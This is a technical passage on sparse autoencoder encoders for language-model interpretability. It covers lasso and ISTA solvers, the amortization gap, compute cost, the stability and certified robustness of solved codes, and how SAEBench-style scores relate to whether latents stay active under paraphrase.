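$$z^*(x) = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The standard lasso also allows negative values. This version keeps latents nonnegative, as SAEs do. A simple solver is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which works as follows:

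1. Start with every latent at zero.
2. Compute the residual $r = x - Dz$, the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained.
3. Score every dictionary direction against the residual: $D^\top r$.
4. Update the code to $\max(0,\; z + \eta\,(D^\top r - \lambda))$, where the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/\lVert D \rVert_2^2$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the code stops changing.

On the first pass the residual equals the activation $x$, so step 4 gives $\max(0,\; \eta D^\top x - \eta\lambda)$, which is a ReLU encoder with a negative bias. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly describes the SAE as a one-layer network trained on the lasso loss.

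Later passes score each latent against the residual, which an SAE can't do, so the part of the activation that latent 1 already accounts for no longer raises latent 2's score. In the three-latent example at $x = (0.9, 0.42)$, with a penalty of 0.1 and a step size of 0.5, the first pass gives $(0.4, 0.388, 0)$. The scores of the first two directions against the residual then fall from 0.9 and 0.876 to 0.267 and 0.248. The second pass gives $(0.484, 0.462, 0)$, and the code converges to $(0.5225, 0.4625, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.0125. The true coefficients are 0.585 and 0.525, so the penalty has shrunk both by 0.0625.

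The ReLU encoder with a bias of −0.3 wrongly turned on latent 2 when the activation contained only $d_1$ at strength 1. For the same activation, the lasso sets latent 1 to 0.9 and latent 2 to 0. Latent 2 stays at 0 because, after subtracting latent 1's contribution, the residual's dot product with $d_2$ is only 0.06, which is less than the penalty.

### The amortization gap

The amortization gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best code for the same dictionary. On the activation with $d_1$ alone, the lasso loss is 0.136 for the biased encoder's code and 0.095 for the best code, so the gap is 0.041.

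O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder can't have zero gap everywhere. They assume $N$ features stored in $M < N$ dimensions, with up to $K \ge 2$ present at once, and a dictionary from which a search could recover the features. Suppose a ReLU encoder returned the exact code for every such activation. When only feature 1 is present, latent 1's score must equal feature 1's strength. When only feature 2 is present, latent 1's score must be zero or negative. Scores are linear, so when both features are present at the same strengths, latent 1's score is the sum of those two scores. That sum must also equal feature 1's strength, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero.

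The same argument applies to every pair, so each encoder row must be perpendicular to every dictionary direction except its own. At most $M$ rows can satisfy this condition in $M$ dimensions, but the SAE needs $N$ of them. In the three-latent example, latent 1's row would have to be the zero vector, because no other vector is perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$.

The theorem concerns recovering exact values for every possible combination of features, and it doesn't establish how large the error must be. O'Neill and colleagues note that it is compatible with older proofs that ReLU encoders recover the right latents with high probability if the features come from a random distribution and the encoder starts near the true dictionary. The argument doesn't apply to encoders with several passes. The theorem also implies little about whether an encoder can identify which latents are active, since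 an encoder whose scores contain some interference can still select the right ones if its thresholds are in the right places.

### What better encoders gained

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated artificial activations from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with 3 present at a time. They compared four methods: a plain SAE; a multilayer perceptron (MLP, here an encoder with an extra hidden layer); sparse coding, which solves for the codes both during and after training; and an SAE with a search that refines its codes after training. They scored each method by how well its latents correlated with the true ones.

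When every method used the true dictionary, the SAE with a search did best, and the MLP beat the plain SAE by nearly 10%. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than any other method. Its lead shrank when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language.

They then trained three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents, using 406 million tokens. The solver was a locally competitive algorithm, a relative of ISTA, with 100 steps per batch. To measure interpretability, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each of 500 latents per method, and a second copy used the explanation to predict which texts would activate the latent. The F1 score combines how many of the activating texts it found with how many of its guesses were right:

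| Encoder | Normalized squared error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Solver, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The solver used about half as many latents as the SAE but had slightly more error, so the table doesn't settle which reconstructs better. The MLP's latents were clearly the most interpretable, though the MLP still predicts the code instead of solving for it. This is evidence against a common worry that a more powerful encoder will find features the language model doesn't use. But the explanations were based on each latent's ten strongest activations, which provide little information about its weak activations, and weakly active latents are the most likely to switch.

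The solver's L0 also depends on the cutoff for counting a latent as active. None of its latents was exactly zero, so the researchers counted those above $10^{-5}$. With a cutoff that low, it is easy to change the active set without changing anything that matters. ISTA avoids this because step 4 sets latents to exactly zero.

O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimised their solver, and an exact lasso algorithm did better than their gradient-based methods on the artificial data. But better solvers have had mixed results on real SAE dictionaries. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) summarises several of these results. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that extra ISTA passes improved reconstruction but barely changed how well simple classifiers could use the latents of a BatchTopK SAE. In a TopK SAE on Gemma, replacing the encoder entirely worsened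 splitting, in which one general latent breaks up into narrower ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) ran a faster solver on fixed SAE dictionaries and still didn't recover the true features in controlled experiments, which suggests the dictionary was the problem.

### The cost per token

Each step of a search takes about as much compute as one pass through the SAE. According to O'Neill and colleagues' formulas, encoding one GPT-2 activation takes about 52 million arithmetic operations with their SAE, about six times as many with the MLP, and about 100 times as many, or 5.2 billion, with 100 steps of refinement. GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, needs roughly 0.25 billion operations to process a token, so the search would take about 20 times as much compute as running the model itself.

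One can cut the number of steps by learning them. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) describes how to unroll ISTA, which means writing $K$ passes as a neural network with $K$ layers:

$$z^{(t+1)} = S_{\theta_t}\bigl(W_t\, z^{(t)} + B_t\, x\bigr)$$

where $S_{\theta_t}$ subtracts a threshold and sets anything below zero to zero. In ISTA, $W_t = I - \eta D^\top D$, $B_t = \eta D^\top$ and $\theta_t = \eta\lambda$ in every layer. Learned ISTA (LISTA) trains these quantities separately for each layer. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), it matches a good solver in 10 to 20 layers, where the solver itself needs over 100 iterations.

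LISTA in this form is impractical for wide dictionaries. $W_t$ has one row and one column for every latent, so with 131,072 latents, a single layer would have 17 billion weights, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B. A practical version would have to keep the factored form $D^\top D$, which gives up much of the freedom in learning $W_t$ that makes LISTA fast.

Matching pursuit is a greedy alternative that takes exactly $k$ steps. Each step picks the direction that best matches the residual and subtracts that direction's contribution. The orthogonal version also recomputes the values of all the chosen latents after each pick. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE from matching pursuit, unrolling the greedy steps so that training can adjust the dictionary through them.

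*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much orthogonal matching pursuit improves SAEs on current language models and how much it slows them down. Its SAEs save memory by giving each dictionary direction only a few learned values. With seven values per direction, 293 times fewer than in a full dictionary, replacing the trained encoder with matching pursuit raised the share of the language model's performance that remains after patching by 0.073 on Qwen2.5 3B and 0.118 on Llama 3.2 1B. With 30 values per direction, most of the remaining gap to an ordinary SAE of the same size also came from the encoder. But on one graphics card, the trained encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second and matching pursuit about 13,000, so a billion tokens would take about nine minutes with the trained encoder and more than 21 hours with matching pursuit.

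Dictionaries are still growing, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) lists as an open question which sparse-coding algorithms can handle tens of millions of latents.

### Is a solved code more stable?

None of the experiments above tested a solved code under attack or measured its paraphrase retention, so the case for its stability is theoretical and each part needs checking.

First, explaining away removes near-ties. In the three-latent example, the shift of 0.002 that makes TopK swap latents 1 and 2 moves the lasso's code by only 0.003, because the lasso keeps both latents on. At $(0.9, 0.42)$, the lasso's active set doesn't change until a shift of 0.37 switches latent 2 off, compared with 0.204 for ReLU and far less for JumpReLU and TopK.

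This comparison favors the lasso because it uses two latents. TopK with $k = 2$ also keeps latents 1 and 2, and changing that active set takes a shift of 0.62. Its code is much less accurate because both values include interference, but its active set is the hardest to change. Some of the lasso's advantage in this example therefore comes from a better choice of the number of latents rather than from solving for the code.

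A more accurate code does not necessarily change less when the activation changes. Without the elastic net's squared penalty, a solved code can change as fast as the inverse of the smallest singular value of the active directions. In the example, that singular value is $\sqrt{0.4}$, so the solved code can change 1.58 times as fast as the activation, compared with 1.31 for the ReLU encoder. The lasso's rate is the minimum needed to separate the two directions without interference, and the ReLU encoder's is lower because it leaves interference in the code.

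This drawback grows as active directions become more parallel, but the solved code still changes more gradually than TopK's. As an activation moves between two directions with a cosine of 0.99 (a distance of 0.14), the lasso shifts gradually from one latent to the other, with both on in between, whereas TopK switches abruptly.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the stronger claim that the lasso's map from activations to codes is "discontinuous", but this isn't true in general. The lasso's residual is the nearest point to the activation in the set of vectors $r$ with $d_i \cdot r \le \lambda$ for every $i$. This set is convex, so when the activation changes, the residual and the reconstruction $x - r$ each change by at most the same distance. The reconstruction is therefore always continuous. If the best code is also unique for every activation, the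 code is continuous too, and it changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the activation.

*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* cites a 2013 result by Tibshirani that the lasso has a unique solution under mild assumptions. Including the same direction twice violates them. If $d_1 = d_2$, any way of dividing a total of 0.5 between the two latents gives the same loss, so the answer depends on the solver. Without duplicates or other exact coincidences, the map from input to latents is steep but continuous.

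Chaudhry and colleagues support this in their appendix, where they tie the stability of the lasso's code to the same inverse singular value, which is finite as long as the active directions are linearly independent. Their explanation of dead latents still holds after the correction because it requires only steepness. But their word suggests a qualitative difference between the lasso and the elastic net, which differ only in degree.

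### How parallel are the directions that fire together?

For a solved code, stability thus turns on whether a real dictionary has near-parallel directions that are active on the same input. The standard measure is the restricted isometry constant $\eta_s$, the smallest number for which

$$(1 - \eta_s)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \eta_s)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

holds for every code $z$ with at most $s$ nonzero latents. When $\eta_s$ is near 0, any $s$ directions are almost perpendicular, and when it reaches 1, some combination of $s$ latents may cancel out.

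The evidence on whether trained SAEs meet this condition conflicts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reports that the dictionaries SAEs learn in practice satisfy an approximate version of it, so their codes are nearly unique. But two directions with a cosine of 0.99 force $\eta_2$ to be at least 0.99, and Chaudhry and colleagues found maximum cosines of 0.986 to 1.000 in their TopK SAEs. A cosine that rounds to 1.000 is at least 0.9995, so on an input where both latents were active, the solved code could change at least about 45 times as fast as the activation. Both findings can be right if such pairs are rare or seldom fire together. Someone could check this by computing the smallest singular value of $D_A$ for the active sets that occur on real text.

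Nelson and colleagues mainly study another kind of instability, in which two training runs on the same data produce different dictionaries. Solving for the sparse code doesn't help with that, because it starts from a fixed dictionary.

Stopping the solver early limits the speed. With a step size of $1/\lVert D \rVert_2^2$, each ISTA pass adds at most $1/\lVert D \rVert_2$ to the code's Lipschitz constant, so after $K$ passes

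$$L \le \frac{K}{\lVert D \rVert_2}$$

A dictionary of 131,000 directions in 3,584 dimensions has a spectral norm of at least 6, so 20 passes of ISTA give a Lipschitz constant of at most 3.3. This holds however many near-duplicates the dictionary contains, because 20 passes are too few to separate them. The bound doesn't cover LISTA, whose weights are unconstrained, or solvers that speed up ISTA with momentum.

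Matching pursuit has no such limit because it selects latents discretely. With one pick it selects the same latent as TopK with $k = 1$ and jumps at the same ties, and a changed first pick alters the residual for all later picks. In the example, after matching pursuit picks latent 1 for the input $(0.9, 0.42)$, directions 2 and 3 tie at 0.336, and either would complete a perfect reconstruction. The lasso objective favors latent 2 because that solution has a smaller sum of values (1.11 instead of 1.74), but greedy selection doesn't take this sum into account. Matching pursuit is therefore the fastest way to get an accurate code, but it lacks the continuity that makes the lasso attractive here.

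### The encoder gap

Continuity doesn't guarantee that the active set stays the same. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora) supplies part of such a guarantee with a margin for solved codes called the encoder gap. In the lasso, the dot product of a latent's direction $d_i$ with the residual $r$ has absolute value exactly $\lambda$ if the latent is active and at most $\lambda$ if it is inactive. So $\lambda - |d_i \cdot r|$ is zero for active latents, and for inactive ones it measures how far they are from switching on. The encoder gap $\tau_s(x)$ is the $(s+1)$-th smallest of these values. If exactly $s$ latents are active, it is the value for the inactive latent closest to switching on. A larger $s$ ignores the closest few.

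Their stability lemma states that if $\tau_s(x) > 2\nu$, then for every shift $\delta$ of length at most $\nu$

$$\lVert z^*(x + \delta) - z^*(x) \rVert \le \frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1 - \eta_s}}$$

The residual moves by at most $\nu$, so each direction's score against it changes by at most $\nu$, and the latents with a large enough gap stay off. Both codes then use only the remaining $s$ latents. The reconstruction also moves by at most $\nu$, so the isometry condition limits how far the code can move. This argument requires a gap of only $\nu$, so the factor of two in the lemma is larger than necessary.

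At $(0.9, 0.42)$ with a penalty of 0.1, the three numbers are 0, 0 and 0.08, so $\tau_2 = 0.08$, and $\eta_2 = 0.6$. The lemma guarantees that if the activation shifts by less than 0.04, the code moves at most 1.58 times as far.

The gap keeps inactive latents from switching on, but it doesn't keep active latents from switching off. An active latent stays on if its value exceeds the distance the code can move, so its margin is its value. Raising the penalty widens the gap but shrinks this margin. In the example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the gap to 0.24, but shrinks latent 2 from 0.4625 to 0.3375, which lowers the shift needed to switch it off from 0.37 to 0.27. Squared error also rises from 0.0125 to 0.1125. Since paraphrase retention counts active latents that stay active, a larger encoder gap could leave retention unchanged or even lower it.

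The lemma is also hard to apply to a real SAE, because computing $\eta_s$ exactly is generally intractable. Sulam and colleagues replace it with a computable upper bound, the Babel function, defined as the largest sum of absolute cosines between one direction and any $s - 1$ others. The guarantee needs this sum to be below 1. For 131,000 random directions in 3,584 dimensions and $s = 50$, it is about 3, and it is probably larger for trained dictionaries, whose directions cluster. The bound then gives no guarantee, even though the true $\eta_s$ may be acceptable.

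### Certified accuracy on images

Sulam and colleagues used the lemma to certify a classifier. A linear classifier reads the solved code, and its prediction can't change for any shift of length up to

$$\nu = \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s(x)}{2},\; \frac{\rho_x \sqrt{1 - \eta_s}}{c_W}\right\}$$

where $\rho_x$ is the lead of the winning class over the runner-up, and $c_W$ is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. The first term keeps the code from changing too much, and the second keeps the remaining change from overturning the decision.

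On 200 test images of handwritten digits, the share of images that the classifier got right with a guarantee was comparable to that of randomized smoothing. Unlike smoothing's guarantee, this one is deterministic and quick to compute. Since no gap can exceed $\lambda$, the certified radius can't exceed $\lambda/2$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.3 allowed larger radii but somewhat reduced accuracy.

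These results came from a much easier setting than an SAE's. The dictionary had fewer directions (256) than the images had pixels (784), and a term in the training loss pushed the directions towards being perpendicular. An SAE with 32 times as many latents as dimensions can't get its directions nearly as close to perpendicular.

### Sparse front ends for classifiers

*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi et al., 2018) uses sparsity to protect a classifier from attack. Its front end rewrites an image in a basis of $N$ perpendicular directions and passes only the $K$ largest coefficients to the classifier. An attacker who changes every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ can shift a linear classifier's output by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels. The front end removes every part of the attack outside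 the $K$ retained directions, which cuts its effect to roughly $K/N$ of its original size, provided the same $K$ coefficients stay the largest. They are certain to do so if the smallest of them is more than twice as large as any change the attack can make to a coefficient. Keeping 1% to 5% of the coefficients worked best on handwritten digits.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compress images with ordinary or sparse principal component analysis and train a classifier on the result. Each sparse component uses only some of the pixels, but the code itself can be dense. Classifiers built on sparse components lost accuracy more slowly under strong attacks. They attribute this in theory to smaller weight norms. This explanation is convincing for attacks that change every pixel slightly, but doubtful for attacks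 limited by total length, because they define sparse components as having length 1. The projection's spectral norm is then at least 1, and ordinary components already achieve that minimum.

Little of this carries over to reading SAE latents. The reduction by $K/N$ depends on the attack being spread thinly over many pixels. An attacker who can shift the activation by a fixed length in any direction can put the whole shift into the directions of the active latents, where the front end removes nothing. The directions in an SAE dictionary also aren't perpendicular, so latents compete with one another, unlike the coefficients of a perpendicular basis.

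The larger difference is that an interpreted activation has no label. A classifier can tolerate a changed code as long as the same class still scores highest, and its weights can learn to ignore unreliable latents. Neither helps someone reading the list of active latents. Without a classification margin $\rho_x$, a guarantee for the active set has to come from the encoder gap and the sizes of the active latents alone.

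A monitor that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless from their latents has a label, so the classifier's certificate could apply to it if its dictionary directions were close enough to perpendicular. But it would have to solve a lasso for every token it checks while the model is running. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* recommends the trained encoder for live use, and matching pursuit only for offline analysis with its most heavily compressed dictionaries.

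## Whether more stable latents are easier to interpret

People interpret SAE latents using labels, which are short descriptions usually written by a language model based on texts that activate each latent. When a latent is active, readers take this as a sign that its label applies. A more stable SAE helps them only if its labels are at least as accurate as before. Researchers have several ways to score label accuracy, but they normally compute the scores on unperturbed inputs.

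### What the usual scores measure

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard collection of tests, and applies eight measures to over 200 SAEs of seven types. The most familiar is the explanation score, a version of the test that O'Neill and colleagues ran, in which a language model predicts from a latent's description which new texts will activate it. The new texts include some that activate the latent, at various strengths, and some random ones. A latent loses points for being active on texts that don't fit its description, but almost none for staying off on texts that do, because few random texts fit any given description. So its score doesn't change if an attacker can switch it off by changing one word. Tian and colleagues' measure of paraphrase retention fills this gap.

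Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment. It picks the $k$ latents (often just one) whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier scores worse if it misses texts that contain the concept, but it is tested only on ordinary, non-adversarial texts.

Absorption comes closest to paraphrase retention because it tests for inputs where a latent should be active but isn't. The test takes the main latent for words starting with a given letter, finds words it misses, and counts a miss as absorption only if another latent covers the word. An attack that silenced every latent for the letter S would therefore improve the absorption score.

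Other tests intervene on latents. RAVEL transfers latent values from one word to another, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still predicting that Parisians speak French. Spurious correlation removal (SCR), the benchmark from the masking experiments, deletes latents so that, for example, a profession classifier stops relying on gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. All three test whether changing the latents has the intended effect, and a change can have that effect even if a reworded prompt would have activated different latents.

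For images, researchers often use a monosemanticity score, which is the average similarity of the images that activate a latent:

$$M_i = \frac{\sum_{a<b} z_i^{(a)} z_i^{(b)}\, c_{ab}}{\sum_{a<b} z_i^{(a)} z_i^{(b)}}$$

Here $z_i^{(a)}$ is latent $i$'s value on image $a$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $c_{ab}$ is the cosine between the two images' embeddings. Suppose a latent has a value of 1 on two dog photos with a cosine of 0.9, and 0.1 on a car that has a cosine of 0.2 with each dog. Its score is $0.94/1.2 \approx 0.78$, compared with 0.43 for an unweighted average. The weak activation barely affects the score, although weak activations are the most likely to switch on or off under a small shift. A third dog photo on which the latent stays off has a weight of zero, so missing it does not lower the score.

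### How much the scores can resolve

Small differences in these scores often mean little. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran six of the SAEBench measures five times each on the same Gemma Scope SAE and computed how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. The threshold was 0.016 for explanation scores and 0.035 for probing with one latent. A newer version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, lowered the probing threshold to 0.004.

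Training adds more randomness. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including one-latent probing on the 5 datasets, a different variant scored best for each seed.

SCR and TPP did worst in the audit. At some settings, both scores fell during training, which would make a barely trained SAE look better than a finished one. At its usual setting, TPP had about zero correlation with how well SAEs recovered the true directions in synthetic data. Baker and Li cite the audit for its SCR result, and Chanin recommends dropping both measures.

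Probing scores tracked the true directions reasonably well, but they level off near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average cosine between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A robust SAE could get considerably worse within that range without visibly changing its probing score.

### Why a label needs a stable latent

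A latent's label lets us infer that the property it names is probably present when the latent is active and probably absent when it is inactive. Explanation scores mostly test the first inference. Paraphrase retention is relevant to the second, which matters most for monitoring because the absence of an alert is supposed to mean that nothing is wrong.

In the JumpReLU SAE that Huang and colleagues studied, about 24% of active latents dropped out when the text was reworded. A latent labelled "requests for medical advice" that drops out this often responds to only some ways of asking for medical advice. Either the label is too broad or the latent is faulty, and both mislead the reader. If the latent stayed active more often after rewording and nothing else changed, the label would be more accurate, more or less by definition.

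Gupte and colleagues make a similar argument about SAEs applied to a changed model. A latent may fail to activate on inputs where it should, or activate where it shouldn't, while the SAE's average reconstruction still looks good. They point out that the fidelity score can be 0.99 even when 5% of the latents behave wrongly, if the others compensate.

This is a good argument for stable latents, but training methods rarely change retention alone.

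### How stability can make labels less accurate

The easiest way to keep a latent on when a text is reworded is to have it respond to more texts. The table compares two hypothetical latents with the same label, for a property that 1% of texts have. The explanation score assumes a test with half activating texts and half random ones, and a judge who always recognises the property. The probing score assumes equal numbers of texts with and without the property, as in Chanin's synthetic tests.

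| | Narrow latent | Broad latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active on texts with the property | 70% | 90% |
| Active on other texts | 0.1% | 1% |
| Activations for which the label is true | 87.6% | 47.6% |
| Explanation score | 93.6% | 73.3% |
| One-latent probing accuracy | 85.0% | 94.5% |

The broad latent would probably have much higher retention, but its label is wrong more than half the time. It scores better on probing because the balanced test has a much smaller share of texts without the property than real data does. The narrow latent gets better explanation scores because they ignore the 30% of texts it misses. Reporting only one of the two scores can therefore make either latent look better, depending on which score is chosen.

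Part of the gain from rank stabilization may be of this kind, since the latents also seemed to become more active on unrelated texts.

An SAE can also become more stable by losing latents. Adversarial training should drop faint features first, by the argument in the section on worst-case perturbations. If the lost latents were rare and hard to describe, the average explanation score would rise even though none of the remaining latents had become easier to interpret. The loss would show up only in explained variance, the number of live latents, or a probe for one of the missing concepts.

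### What an L0 that is too low does

Lowering $k$ also makes rare latents more stable under paraphrase, and sparse codes are easier to read. But if $k$ is smaller than the number of features present, training pushes the SAE toward the wrong directions.

If two perpendicular features each have strength 1, and half of all inputs contain only feature 1 while the other half contain both, the true L0 is 1.5. A TopK SAE with the correct dictionary and $k = 1$ must omit one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.5. If its second latent instead points along $(0.71, 0.71)$, halfway between the two features, the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly with one active latent. Training will favor this dictionary, although its second latent represents a mixture of the two features.

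The mixture also hurts stability. When feature 2 joins feature 1, the latent for feature 1 switches off, even though feature 1 hasn't changed. If someone added a detail to a text, the original latent would disappear, much as the latents for "shovel" did when Bolik and colleagues added adjectives. So a low $k$ can raise retention for rewordings that leave the features unchanged and lower it for edits that add a feature.

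*Sparse but Wrong* shows this effect in training. The experiments use artificial activations made of perpendicular features, so the correct dictionary is known. In the smallest experiment, five features are each present on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2, and one feature is positively correlated with each of the others. The researchers started an SAE at the correct dictionary but held its L0 at 1.8. Training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the shared feature. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

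In a larger version with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore make the correct SAE look worse. Every latent was affected at an L0 of 5, while an L0 of 18 produced some mixed latents but left many correct. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 didn't fully recover.

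Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so the researchers looked for a measurable sign of mixed latents. Mixed latents share components, so their directions overlap more. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine between dictionary directions was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Probing over more than 100 tasks also worked best near 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

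The evidence for 200 as a target is weaker than the evidence that L0 matters. On one Gemma layer the cosine curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and the researchers recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, since explanation scores often improve as L0 falls, while absorption and RAVEL scores improve as it rises. The recommendations may differ because they are based on different measures. Despite this disagreement, using a small $k$ to gain stability is a problem, because with 32 or 64 active latents, an SAE trained on a model the size of Gemma 2 2B is probably already in the range where latents mix.

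### Penalising the latents that TopK rejects

A more promising approach leaves $k$ alone and changes the scores that compete for places. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, test two penalties on TopK SAEs for image models. Let $B$ be the set of latents that TopK selects at least once in a batch, and $a_i = \max(0, s_i)$. The off-support penalty adds up the positive scores of latents that TopK rejected on this input:

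$$R_{\text{off}}(x) = \sum_{i \in B,\; i \notin A(x)} a_i$$

The ratio penalty covers the selected latents as well:

$$R_{\text{ratio}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in B} a_i^2}}$$

The ratio is 1 when a single score is positive and 2 when four scores are equal, whatever their size, so penalising it favours concentrated codes without shrinking the scores. Restricting both penalties to $B$ matters because reconstruction error can't push a latent back up if it is never selected. Without the restriction, the off-support penalty left 933 dead latents instead of 25 in one setting.

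The SAEs had 8,192 latents and encoded image embeddings from three frozen models, on two datasets, with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128 and three seeds for each setting. These are the results on ImageNet photographs at $k = 64$:

| Image model | Explained variance: none / off-support / ratio | Monosemanticity: none / off-support / ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.824 / 0.824 / 0.826 | 0.464 / 0.505 / 0.483 |
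| SigLIP2 | 0.827 / 0.828 / 0.830 | 0.576 / 0.591 / 0.575 |
| Supervised classifier | 0.808 / 0.810 / 0.824 | 0.239 / 0.309 / 0.289 |

The off-support penalty improved the monosemanticity score in all 18 settings and barely worsened reconstruction. The researchers chose the penalty's strength to maximise this score on validation images, so the gain is somewhat inflated, but they report that it held over a broad range of strengths. The latents also became purer with respect to image labels. For the supervised classifier at $k = 32$, the average share of a latent's activations that came from its most common class rose from 24.4% to 38.4%. This can't be because all the latents fired less often, since $k$ still fixes the number selected per image and few latents died.

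The off-support penalty should also affect stability, because it pushes rejected scores towards zero and leaves the selected ones almost unchanged, which widens the margin at the cutoff. Huang and colleagues' global margin objective was also meant to widen this margin, but it quadrupled the squared error. The difference may be that the off-support penalty acts gently on all rejected scores, whereas the margin objective requires a minimum gap on every input. But Jacquier and colleagues didn't perturb any images or measure the gap. They report robustness only to a change in $k$ after training. When they kept more latents than the SAE had trained with, reconstruction got worse for plain TopK and barely changed under either penalty, which suggests that the penalties had made the rejected scores small.

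The ratio penalty could make the set of active latents less stable. It made the largest scores larger and the scores fall faster down the ranking. The last few selected latents may then sit close to zero, where a small shift can turn them on or off. This would matter little to a classifier that uses the strongest latents, but more to someone who reads the whole list.

### Scoring SAEs on a pruned model

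The penalties change the SAE but not its inputs, whereas Gupte and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and shifted its input activations by pruning the model. They tested magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest half of the weights, Wanda, which also considers the weights' inputs, and SparseGPT, which tries to minimise the change in each layer's output. They then ran several SAEBench tests, and the table averages the results over all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. In the fidelity column, 1 means that patching in the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 means that it does as much harm as deleting the activation.

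| Model | Fidelity | Absorption (lower is better) | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.987 | 0.084 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Magnitude | 0.968 | 0.080 | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 0.987 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 0.986 | 0.083 | 0.230 | 0.033 |

Under magnitude pruning, fidelity fell by about 2%, SCR by 36% and TPP by 71%. Gupte and colleagues conclude that average fidelity hides damage to individual latents. This is the closest published evidence that interpretability suffers when latents respond badly to a shift, but it relies on SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises against using. Chanin's tests compared different SAEs, whereas the SAE here is the same throughout, so a drop of this size is probably meaningful. However, the pruned model might represent gender and profession less clearly, in which case even a perfectly stable SAE would show a drop.

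Absorption fell slightly after every kind of pruning. But at the last layer, magnitude pruning cut it by more than half, from 0.172 to 0.076, while explained variance fell from 0.863 to 0.719. Absorption plausibly fell because the measure doesn't count a word as absorbed when every latent misses it. If so, absorption is a poor guide to whether latents survive a disturbance.

The theory behind the experiment explains only part of the results. It assumes that the SAE has a Lipschitz constant, which the JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma lack, and predicts that damage grows with perturbation energy, the average squared shift that pruning causes at a layer. Magnitude pruning had roughly twice the energy of the other methods and did the most harm, as predicted. But SparseGPT had less energy than Wanda in every group of layers and still did worse on explained variance and SCR. The middle layers had the lowest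 energy but were damaged most. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to shifts that build up in earlier layers, which a layer's own energy doesn't include. The experiment therefore can't show whether an SAE with a lower Lipschitz constant would have kept its latents more interpretable.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Testing whether a robust SAE is easier to interpret requires comparing it with a baseline that differs only in the training method.

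L0 should be matched first, because differences in L0 can easily outweigh the effect under study. In Jacquier and colleagues' experiments on a supervised classifier, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the baseline's monosemanticity from 0.346 to 0.155, a larger change than either penalty produced at any fixed $k$. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training both kinds of SAE at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. *Sparse but Wrong* gives a reason to include 200 and perhaps go higher, because SAEs can mix features when L0 is too low, and comparing two SAEs that both do this is a poor test of either method. With JumpReLU or BatchTopK, L0 should also match on the disturbed inputs, because a shift can change the number of active latents.

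The SAEs being compared need to have the same dictionary width, because widening the dictionary can improve one score and worsen another. When Karvonen and colleagues widened their SAEs from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, explanation scores generally rose, but absorption got worse for nearly every type of SAE. A robust method that worked only at small widths would therefore look good on absorption just because its dictionaries were small.

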